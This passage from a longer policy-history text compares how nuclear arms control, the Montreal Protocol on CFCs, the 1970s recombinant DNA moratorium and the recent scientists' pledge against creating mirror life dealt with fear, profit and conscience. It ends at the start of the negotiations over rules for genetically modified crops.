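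In the 1960s, a Pugwash study group on biological weapons, whose work Meselson took part in, tried out laboratory inspections in several European countries. The convention that governments then wrote did not include inspections. Pugwash and Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, but the prize does not show that Pugwash changed what governments did, and much of the testimony about its influence comes from participants, who have a natural interest in crediting it. Soviet delegates also needed their government's permission to travel, so the meetings could work as a channel only while their government wanted one. There is good evidence that Pugwash carried technical ideas between governments, but little evidence that governments would have behaved differently without it.

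### Fear, interest or taboo

Fear of harm explains the timing of arms negotiations better than the terms of the treaties. The bombing of Hiroshima put international control of nuclear weapons on the agenda, and the Cuban missile crisis revived talks on a test ban. But the great powers kept what they valued most each time, much as a realist would have predicted. They went on testing underground, the five recognised nuclear states kept their bombs, and the United States gave up biological weapons that its generals had little use for.

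The realist account has more trouble explaining why no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The United States fought enemies that had no nuclear weapons in Korea and Vietnam, yet it accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this to a taboo, arguing that officials came to see nuclear weapons as something a civilised country does not use, even when using them might have helped. Fear is a rival explanation, since American leaders also worried about drawing in the Soviet Union or China and about setting a precedent that others might follow. The archives contain both kinds of reasoning, sometimes from the same official.

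Surveys suggest that the taboo is weaker among the public than Tannenwald's account implies. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike on a city would save 20,000 American soldiers. A majority approved of the strike, even when it would kill two million Iranian civilians. Survey respondents do not carry a president's responsibility, so leaders may still observe the taboo, but the results suggest that voters might not enforce it.

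The taboo on using nuclear weapons has also not become a taboo on possessing them. In 2017, after a campaign by a coalition of non-profit groups, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of the nine nuclear-armed countries has joined it. The moral rule against biological weapons extends to possession. No government today admits to having them or claims a right to them, whereas nuclear-armed governments parade their missiles. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme even from most of its own officials. That secrecy is evidence that the norm had some force, because exposure would have been damaging, but the norm did not stop the programme.

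## Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer

The arms treaties mostly covered weapons that governments could do without, but the Montreal Protocol of 1987 required them to give up chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used to keep food cold, fill spray cans and clean electronic parts in a business worth about a billion dollars a year. Every country has since joined. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, they have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. Fear and profit both contributed, and the order of events helps to distinguish their effects.

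### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and damage crops. CFCs reach that height because they are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Their stability also made them attractive as refrigerants, since they don't catch fire or poison people. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air.

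In a 1974 paper in *Nature*, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂). The chlorine monoxide then reacts with a free oxygen atom, which releases the chlorine (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). Because the chlorine comes out unchanged, one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it.

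Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss, but the prediction put many Americans off CFC sprays. Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its products. The US government banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses of CFCs kept growing.

### From Vienna to Montreal

In March 1985 about twenty governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It committed them to share research but did not limit any chemicals. Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Scientists had expected a slow decline over many decades. The loss is worst over Antarctica because a ring of winter winds traps very cold air there. Clouds in that air convert chlorine from harmless compounds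 into forms that attack ozone when the sun returns in spring.

Scientists argued for two years over whether chlorine or some natural process had caused the ozone hole. According to Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, the hole changed the politics anyway, because a "hole" frightened the public in a way that a declining trend could not. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, acting on a harm they suspected but had not yet proved. Strong evidence that chlorine was responsible came out just after the signing, from research flights over Antarctica.

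### What the protocol requires

The original protocol required industrial countries to freeze their production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989, cut them by a fifth from 1993 and halve them from 1998. Developing countries that used few CFCs per person got ten extra years. In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC production entirely by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

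Members could move this fast because an unusual clause lets them speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list through an "adjustment". An adjustment binds every member about six months after official notice, and national parliaments don't need to ratify it. Members try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds vote is enough if they fail. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The first agreement could therefore be modest, because members could tighten it later without starting again.

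A second set of rules restricts trade with countries outside the protocol. Starting in 1990, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members. Later, they also had to stop exporting CFCs to non-members and importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Members considered banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards, but decided that this was impractical. Non-members that could show they were keeping to the limits were exempt from the restrictions.

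The third issue was money. Industrial countries used more than 80 per cent of the world's CFCs, and developing countries objected to paying for a problem they had not caused. China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol. In 1990 the industrial countries agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs of switching, such as re-equipping a factory to make refrigerators without CFCs. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, to rise to $240 million if China and India joined, and both had joined by 1992. However, governments refused to make companies license their patents to poorer countries.

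In November 2026, members agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million carried over from earlier years. The previous three-year budget was $965 million.

### Why countries joined

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the protocol would bring Americans about $3,575 billion in benefits by 2165 and cost them about $21 billion, in 1985 dollars. If the United States made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still be about $1,373 billion. Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer deaths, many among people not yet born, so the totals depend heavily on how we value lives far in the future. But even if the true benefit were one fiftieth of the estimate, the benefits of acting alone would have exceeded the costs.

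The United States therefore stood to gain from cutting CFCs whatever other countries did, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. It also had a strong reason to persuade others to make cuts, since about $2,200 billion of its benefit depended on them. Other countries had less to gain, because ozone loss is slight near the equator and people with darker skin are less prone to skin cancer. Companies could also move CFC production to countries outside the treaty and sell from there.

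Scott Barrett, whose work on global public goods appeared earlier, argued that the trade restrictions solved both problems and made the agreement self-enforcing. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 101 similar countries. Each loses 10 by joining, after counting its own gain from a healthier ozone layer, and loses 0.2 for every country it can no longer trade with. If *k* of the other 100 countries have joined, a country that stays out loses 0.2*k*. A country that joins loses 10 plus 0.2(100 − *k*), because it can't trade with the countries still outside. Joining is the better choice only when *k* is above 75, but then it is better even for a country that cares little about ozone.

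To avoid getting stuck below the tipping point, the protocol took effect only after at least eleven countries with two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals had ratified it. Members could also carry out the threat to keep out foreign goods containing CFCs without hurting themselves much, because a country that has given up CFCs protects its own manufacturers by doing so. Punishment by a large group is usually weak because it harms the members who impose it.

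Members hardly ever had to use the trade restrictions, because almost every country joined. This is what Barrett's theory predicts, but it also makes the restrictions' effect hard to measure. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, is the usual example of a country that joined because of the restrictions, in 1992. China and India faced the same restrictions but would not join without the fund, so the threat alone was not enough.

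### DuPont's change of position

The American company DuPont had almost a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs, and for twelve years it resisted rules on them. In 1975 it promised to stop production if credible research showed a serious danger, while warning that CFC-related industry was worth $8 billion a year to the American economy. In September 1986 it changed course and called for a worldwide limit. DuPont still saw no immediate hazard from current emissions, but it conceded that science could not specify a safe rate of growth.

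There is good evidence that profit mattered. After the American ban on sprays, manufacturers had too much capacity, and Maxwell and Briscoe found that inflation-adjusted CFC prices stayed flat for more than a decade. The substitutes were harder to make, so DuPont would have fewer competitors, and it expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs. Customers would not pay that while CFCs were on sale, so only governments could create the market. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the signing. In 1988 the head of its CFC division spoke of "a billion-pound market", meaning pounds by weight.

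But the timing suggests that profit did not come first. DuPont had found several possible substitutes by the late 1970s but stopped funding the research in the early 1980s, when new studies predicted less ozone loss and the Reagan administration showed little interest in further rules. Greenpeace's *Du Pont*, a hostile account, attributes the decision to the lack of political pressure. If DuPont had already seen regulation as its route to profit, it would probably have continued the research.

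Between then and 1986, scientists discovered the ozone hole, CFC use began growing again, and American regulation became likely. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a non-profit group, sued the EPA in 1984 to make it act. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, ran computer models and found that continued growth in CFC use would cause significant ozone loss in almost every case they tried. Steed and the head of the industry's lobby group also believed that the US would impose strict rules unless companies acted first.

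DuPont had most reason to fear a rule that applied only in the United States. European governments had rejected the American ban on sprays, and American producers had lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market as a result. A treaty would bind the European producers too, so fear of rivals, which usually makes agreement harder, gave a powerful company a reason to want one. DuPont also preferred the protocol's slower timetable to the ten-year phase-out that the EPA wanted.

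In March 1988 an international panel that included McFarland reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. DuPont announced within a week that it would stop making CFCs altogether. A company official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. That may be true, but DuPont had settled on substitutes two years earlier, so fewer financial questions remained.

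How much credit the profit motive deserves depends partly on how ready the substitutes were. Steed told the Los Angeles Times in 1988 that DuPont's main candidate, known as 134a, looked good but came without guarantees, and the company expected safety tests to take at least five more years. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025) found that the protocol increased both scientific research and innovation on alternatives. A summary of that work goes further and attributes almost all of the science and innovation on substitutes to the rules that followed Montreal. This is hard to reconcile with DuPont's research in the 1970s, which had already identified molecules that might work. But in 1987, most of the work needed to turn those molecules into tested products had yet to be done. The prospect of regulation made DuPont's shelved research programme commercially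 worthwhile, which then gave the company a reason to support regulation.

DuPont's business did not go entirely to plan. Electronics companies switched to cleaning with water or to processes that needed no cleaning, so DuPont lost its most profitable remaining CFC customers. Congress taxed windfall profits and limited some of the substitutes. In 1992 Greenpeace had an East German manufacturer build a refrigerator cooled by ordinary hydrocarbons and left the design unpatented. Similar models are now common around the world. By the time of these setbacks, the phase-out was law, so it no longer depended on DuPont's profits.

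### The missing CFC-11

For years, checks on compliance relied largely on governments' own figures. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues reported that those figures could not be right. The amount of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, was falling only half as fast as it had before 2012. Old foam still leaks the gas, but not enough to explain the change. The team calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, although countries reported almost no production. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, so the source was in the north, and other pollutants in the air reaching Hawaii suggested it was in eastern Asia.

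The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a non-profit campaign group, then contacted foam makers in China. Eighteen companies in ten provinces acknowledged using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used readings from stations in South Korea and Japan, together with models of the winds, to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Nobody has located the rest, partly because large areas of the world have no station close enough.

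China's government inspected more than a thousand companies, destroyed illegal production equipment and prosecuted some offenders. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level, and the treaty's members had imposed no penalty. China may have acted because it had received more from the Multilateral Fund than any other country, or because it was facing public embarrassment. The episode shows that small firms will break a rule to save a little money long after the large producers have accepted it.

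The gaps in monitoring remain. At their meeting in November 2026, members could not agree on arrangements for new stations in regions that lack them. They also discussed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that is more plentiful in the air than reported emissions would explain, but only encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily.

### Why CFCs were easier than most technologies

Fewer than half a dozen major producers dominated the CFC industry, by Maxwell and Briscoe's count, so negotiators had few companies to win over. CFCs made up so little of a refrigerator's price that a substitute costing several times as much barely changed what customers paid. No government thought its security depended on CFCs. Each tonne avoided did some good on its own, so a country could start cutting without waiting for others.

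The greatest advantage in regulating CFCs may have been that they are easy to measure. They have no significant natural source and stay in the air for decades, so a few stations can check the world's total without anyone entering a factory. The American drug companies that objected to biological inspections would have had no reason to object to this kind of monitoring. It could not detect embryo editing or AI training, because neither releases a telltale gas.

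### Recovery and the Kigali Amendment

If countries keep to current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from the 2022 scientific assessment, as reported in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

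One year's ozone hole is a poor guide to progress. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole among the five weakest since 1992, while NOAA (2026) ranks the 2026 hole, which averaged 25 million square kilometres, as the seventh largest in 48 years. Unusually strong polar winds caused most of the difference. The 2026 hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the air had contained as much ozone-destroying chemical as it did in 2000.

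An exemption from 1987 is a bigger concern. The protocol does not limit CFCs and similar chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that at current emission levels this exemption would delay recovery by about seven years, to around 2073. EIA reports that members discussed the exemption for hours without reaching a decision.

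The newest part of the treaty covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many uses. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases. Under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, industrial countries must cut them by 85 per cent by 2036, and developing countries by 80 or 85 per cent by the mid-2040s. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that 175 of the protocol's 198 parties have ratified the amendment. Almost all parties have met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

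Profit helped again, because American chemical companies already had replacements to sell and lobbied for the amendment before the US Senate approved it by 69 votes to 27 in 2022. The Multilateral Fund is paying for plans in 91 developing countries. The trade restrictions have not yet had an effect, because until 2033 members may still trade HFCs with the 23 parties that have not ratified the amendment.

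## Research moratoria called by scientists: recombinant DNA and mirror life

Governments and chemical companies bargained for years over the ozone treaty. In July 1974, eleven American biologists halted some recombinant DNA research with a one-page letter in *Science*. They had no treaty, law or inspectors to enforce the halt, and the danger they described had not yet hurt anyone. Fifty years later, another group of scientists asked the world never to create mirror life, which some of them had hoped to make. If conscience can replace profit and fear, these two cases should show it. Judging whether they do requires knowing what the scientists gave up and what else they had to worry about.

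### Joining DNA from different organisms

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. Certain enzymes cut DNA at particular sequences and leave short, loose ends. Two pieces cut by the same enzyme have matching ends, so they stick together, and another enzyme seals the join. Scientists can use this method to insert a frog's gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry alongside their main chromosome. They can then put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the frog's gene along with its own each time it divides.

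Most laboratories used *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*. In 1971 Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned him to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. By June 1973 the technique had become much easier, and scientists at a conference on nucleic acids in New Hampshire voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks. The academy asked Berg for help.

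### The letter of 1974

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked scientists only to think carefully before using DNA from animals in this way. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay would hold back some research.

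Many scientists protested against the moratorium, an agreed and usually temporary halt to research, but all of them observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories, so the evidence for compliance is only that no breach came to light.

Time's *Doomsday* found only one earlier example of such self-policing. In 1939 a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic research that might help Germany. The appeal failed because one laboratory, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris, published its results anyway, which makes the biologists' success more surprising.

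### Asilomar and the rules that followed

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end the halt. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) said that most of the work should go ahead, and proposed four levels of precautions to match the estimated risk.

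| Estimated risk | Typical experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations unlikely to make an organism more harmful or harder to treat | Restricted access, safety cabinets, no pipetting by mouth |
| Moderate | Work with a real chance of producing a harmful organism, including most work with animal viruses | Gloves, inward airflow, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
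| High | Work that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

The weakened bacteria were the most original part of the plan. Walls and airlocks depend on people following procedures, but a strain that cannot survive outside the laboratory reduces the risk even when somebody makes a mistake. Participants agreed to share such strains freely, which made the rules easier to follow. A few experiments stayed off limits, including work with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, work with toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria able to make a harmful product.

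In June 1976 the NIH issued detailed guidelines that were stricter in several respects than the Asilomar proposals. Universities that broke them risked losing their grants, but private companies could ignore them. Britain had begun a review in 1974, and that year the Medical Research Council told its scientists to observe the halt. In 1976 the British government set up an advisory group that included trade unionists and members of the public as well as scientists. Canada, West Germany and Japan issued guidelines over the next three years, drawing on the American and British models. No treaty required any of this, but the governments had similar worries and their scientists wanted to keep working with foreign colleagues.

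The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978, after tests suggested that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the gut and that the feared hazards were unlikely. By the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval. The Asilomar participants had expected to revise the rules as they learned more, which made the rules easier to accept. The relaxation also meant that scientists never had to sustain a major sacrifice for long.

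### Why the halt held without a treaty

Few laboratories could do the work in 1974, and many depended on one another for materials. Stanley Cohen of Stanford, who signed the letter, supplied other scientists with the plasmid he had developed and asked them to agree not to use it for the riskiest experiments or pass it on. Anyone planning a forbidden experiment might therefore have needed help from someone who had called for the halt.

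Almost all these laboratories also relied on public money, so a researcher who defied the letter would have had to explain this to a funder. The researcher would also have had to publish the results to get credit for them, and other scientists would then have known at once. Reputation therefore worked as a free form of verification.

A scientist's main fear about rivals is that one of them will publish first. A halt that everyone observes removes this fear because nobody falls behind. The biologists were therefore in something close to an assurance game. The temptation to cheat was small because the halt lasted only about seven months and let most research in the field continue.

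### Laws, lawsuits and the first biotechnology companies

Conscience best explains how the recombinant DNA moratorium began. Berg gave up his experiment in 1971, before politicians had taken an interest or anyone had a product to sell. The scientists who signed the 1974 letter included those most likely to make the next discoveries, and they asked themselves to wait too.

By the time of Asilomar, the scientists had other reasons for caution. On the last evening, lawyers warned that a technician who fell ill could sue the scientist in charge, and that government safety officials could intervene. Accounts of the meeting often credit this session with the near-unanimous agreement the next morning. Many scientists thought that strict rules of their own would keep legislators away, but the geneticist Joshua Lederberg feared that written guidelines would become law. James Watson, who had signed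 the letter, now wanted to end the halt without special rules.

The scientists had reason to fear legislation. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills, some of which would have extended the NIH rules to companies and added penalties. Scientists and universities lobbied against them, and none passed. If the researchers had cared only about safety, they might have welcomed a law that also bound private firms, but they wanted rules they could help write and later loosen.

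Some of the people judging the danger soon stood to profit if the research was found safe. In November 1974, during the halt, Stanford applied for a patent on the gene-joining method that Cohen had developed with Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco. Licences eventually earned about $255 million. In April 1976 Boyer, who had also signed the letter, helped to found Genentech, the first company devoted to the new technique. The patent and the company do not prove that either man signed for gain, and a halt was more likely to delay a product than to speed it up.

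The first serious breach came in work with obvious commercial value. Early in 1977, while racing a Harvard group to copy the insulin gene, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said they destroyed the copies and repeated the work with an approved plasmid, but the public learned of the breach only months later. The breach posed little danger, but it is a warning about professional norms, because respected scientists broke a rule within a year of its introduction, when following it might have made them lose the race.

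### What Asilomar left out

The organisers kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda. Omitting weapons looks worse in hindsight, because Soviet scientists attended the conference while their government was building Biopreparat, the network of institutes that hid its weapons programme and later used genetic engineering in it. Better laboratory precautions could not stop a state from making dangerous organisms deliberately.

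Critics also objected to who made the decisions. The activist group Science for the People sent the conference an open letter demanding a role for laboratory workers and the public. The historian Susan Wright later argued that the organisers had turned the political question of who should decide how people use genetic engineering into a technical question about containment. Scientists could answer that question by themselves, so they kept control.

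Berg defended the narrow agenda on practical grounds. The participants had three and a half days, and he thought debating ethics or weapons would have kept them from agreeing on safety. Molecular biologists also had no special authority on moral questions. Journalists attended, so the discussion was not secret. Governments had already signed a treaty against biological weapons.

This is a fair explanation of how the conference reached agreement so fast, but it does not show that the public had to be absent. Events in Cambridge suggest it did not, because ordinary people there who had time to study the matter came to much the same conclusion as the scientists. The city appointed a panel of residents, none of them working in the field, who spent months questioning experts on both sides. In early 1977 the panel recommended letting the research go ahead with a few precautions beyond those of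 the NIH, and the council agreed.

About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary. This time the organisers put biological weapons and the use of AI in biology on the programme, and invited social scientists and people from a wider range of countries. Berg, who died in 2023, had written in 2008 that scientists at public institutions should work with the public on rules early, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field. In Stanford Law School's *Of Science, CRISPR-Cas9, and Asilomar*, the law professor Hank Greely described the original halt as "totally informal and non-binding", although it led to official rules in the United States and abroad. He also observed that scientists had once found it easy to swear off heritable genome editing because nobody could do it yet. The same caution applies to the anniversary meeting's main new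 promise, which concerned mirror life.

### What mirror life would be

Many of the molecules in living things have a mirror-image form, as a left hand mirrors a right. All known life builds DNA from right-handed components and proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror organism would have all of these molecules reversed. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it proceeds in small steps and all the molecules would have to switch at once.

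Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, and drug developers want them because the body breaks them down slowly. Unlike these molecules, a mirror bacterium could reproduce, and the same resistance to breakdown might protect it from immune systems and from the viruses and microbes that normally limit bacterial populations. In the worst case, it would spread like an invasive species and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants.

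Glickstein and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to make a mirror organism in ten to thirty years. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* report of July 2026 suggests that rapid progress in AI, DNA synthesis and laboratory automation could eventually enable dangerous advances in mirror biology.

### The warning of December 2024

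In *Opening remarks* (Smith, 2025), James Smith of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit, traced the idea that mirror life could be dangerous to a 1992 letter in *Science*, which advised anyone hoping to make such life to consider the danger before starting. A magazine article raised the concern again in 2010. Neither warning stopped the research. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that public funders in the European Union, the United States and China supported mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019.

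In 2024 a working group finally studied the risks in detail and produced a technical report of about 300 pages, which Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) summarised in *Science* as *Confronting risks of mirror life*. The article's 38 signers worked in nine countries, including China, India and Brazil, and had expertise ranging from immunology to plant disease. They included two Nobel laureates, the chemist Gregory Winter and the biologist Jack Szostak. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence showed that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Accidents happen even in the best laboratories, and anyone who had learned the method could make a version without the safeguards.

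Most of the signers at first doubted the danger, and several had wanted to make mirror bacteria. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, the first author, had been working towards a mirror cell but stopped after studying the risks. George Church of Harvard had described the attractions of mirror life in a 2012 book. The warning is more believable because some signers were arguing against their own research plans rather than a competitor's.

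In its 1974 letter, Berg's committee had asked for a pause until somebody assessed the hazards. Adamala and colleagues went further, asking for a permanent halt unless somebody could show that the hazards were not serious. They recommended that governments or institutions ban research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to pay for it. They also wanted limits on making a complete set of mirror genes or proteins, and suggested monitoring purchases of some of the ingredients. They recommended no new restrictions on other mirror molecules.

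At the Asilomar anniversary, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life. Two of the signers wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as they knew, all work towards mirror bacteria had stopped. They also argued that self-restraint was not enough, because it would not stop someone determined to do harm.

### The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund

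Scientists founded the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund to organise this discussion and turn it into policy. The Sloan Foundation's *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund* describes an early grant for talks led by scientists. The fund helped arrange international conferences at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September. It also asked the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, to hold a workshop. GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter from biosecurity groups, lists further meetings with immunologists and national ethics councils, and plans for more in Singapore and with Africa's science academies.

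The evidence that organised effort made a difference is better here than for the Pugwash conferences. Isolated warnings in 1992 and 2010 had little visible effect, but the research stopped soon after a group did a full assessment and took it to the people involved. Progress in the underlying science may explain part of the difference, since the danger had previously seemed too remote to study.

The fund's role has also raised questions about influence. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a debate in Geneva, contrasts the public agencies that paid for early mirror research with the philanthropies behind much of the recent alarm. Some of these philanthropies belong to networks concerned with human extinction and the far future. A funder's worldview can affect which risks get attention, but it does not make a biological claim false, and anyone can challenge the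 technical report because it is public.

However, not every later warning is independent confirmation. The World Health Organization agreed in its *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) that mirror life could plausibly be catastrophic, but its account relies heavily on the *Science* article and the report behind it.

### From a promise to rules

Funders have acted first. Several in the United States have said they will not support attempts to create mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Withholding funding worked in the 1970s, but it has the same weakness now as it did then, because it cannot stop people who don't need the funders' money.

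In 2025, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror life, but the committee cannot bind UNESCO's members. According to the United Nations University, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board judged the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life extraordinarily high. WHO directed governments to its existing guidance on risky biological research and set no new rule. The UK government promised in July 2026 to work with experts and industry to identify and reduce the risks. The Biological Weapons Convention applies to biological agents whatever their origin, so it already covers mirror bacteria made as weapons, but it permits peaceful research.

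After American and Chinese experts met in Beijing in November 2025, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit group, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly called for national and international frameworks against mirror life. In their statement, which NTI published, they wrote that such organisms "should never be created". The talks were unofficial, so neither government has to act on them.

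These rivals can agree easily because neither has much to gain from going first. Mirror bacteria might produce mirror drugs, but chemists can make those drugs in other ways. As weapons, the bacteria would threaten the country that released them as much as its enemy. A government has little profit to give up and little fear of falling behind, so it would choose restraint even if it cared nothing for other countries. The greater danger comes from a reckless scientist or a group that wants mass destruction. Because one such person or group could undo everyone else's restraint, protection from mirror life is a weakest-link good, like defence against other released pathogens.

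### The dissenters and the disputed line

Some scientists think the alarm is premature. Cara (2026) asked several experts for *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, said a working mirror bacterium would be far beyond anything now possible. He considered much of the discussion speculative because nobody knows whether such a bacterium could survive outside controlled conditions. Another expert did not take the threat seriously at all, because no one has come close to making mirror life.

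A halt is least disruptive before anyone has built a career or a company on the research, so mirror life being far off is a weak argument against acting early. Robinson's uncertainty about whether mirror organisms could survive is a better objection. Adamala and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis was uncertain too, but they argued that the possible harm was irreversible and the benefits small. Waiting would therefore sacrifice little even if they are wrong about the harm.

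That reply works less well for the research that leads up to mirror life. WHO notes that some scientists would stop short of making a mirror ribosome, the reversed form of the structure in which cells make proteins. Such a ribosome could also make mirror proteins for medicine, so a ban would mean giving up that use. At the debate in Geneva, Gérard Escher of GESDA, a Swiss foundation, argued for a few clear and narrow red lines instead of sweeping rules against every possible danger. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a 2025 American biosafety meeting where more than 125 participants instead discussed how safety rules could develop alongside the science, rather than whether the work should ever take place.

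An audience member in Geneva asked how the rest of the world could hold countries to account if only a dozen could afford the research and those same countries set the limits. Escher and another speaker pointed to the Montreal Protocol and CERN, where they thought broad benefits had sustained cooperation. But the Montreal Protocol also had trade restrictions, a fund for poorer countries and a gas that anyone could measure from a distance. The promise not to make mirror life has none of these advantages. Scientists have kept it so far, but they cannot yet make mirror life.

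## Genetically modified crops and gene drives

No one had a product to lose when scientists promised not to make mirror life, but genetically modified crops were already on sale when governments began arguing over common rules for them. American farmers started planting modified soybeans and maize on a large scale in 1996, using seed that companies had developed with recombinant DNA, and much of Europe did not want to buy the harvest. Gene drives, which can spread a genetic change through a wild population, have no such market. Charities fund the best-known project, which aims to reduce malaria and has nothing to sell. If people distrust a technology because of profit, that project should have won consent more easily than the seed companies did.

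### What exporters and importers wanted

In 1995 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty on protecting nature, decided to negotiate rules for moving living modified organisms across borders. A living modified organism is a plant, animal or microbe with a new combination of genetic material made by modern biotechnology. The term covers a modified soybean that can sprout but not the oil made from it.

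Five blocs formed during the talks, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 12–19 March 2008* (2008) lists their members. The Miami Group consisted of the agricultural exporters Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay. Most developing countries belonged to the Like-minded Group. The European Union (EU) was a bloc of its own, and the countries of central and eastern Europe formed another. The Compromise Group, which included Japan, Mexico, Norway and Switzerland, tried to help the other blocs reach agreement.

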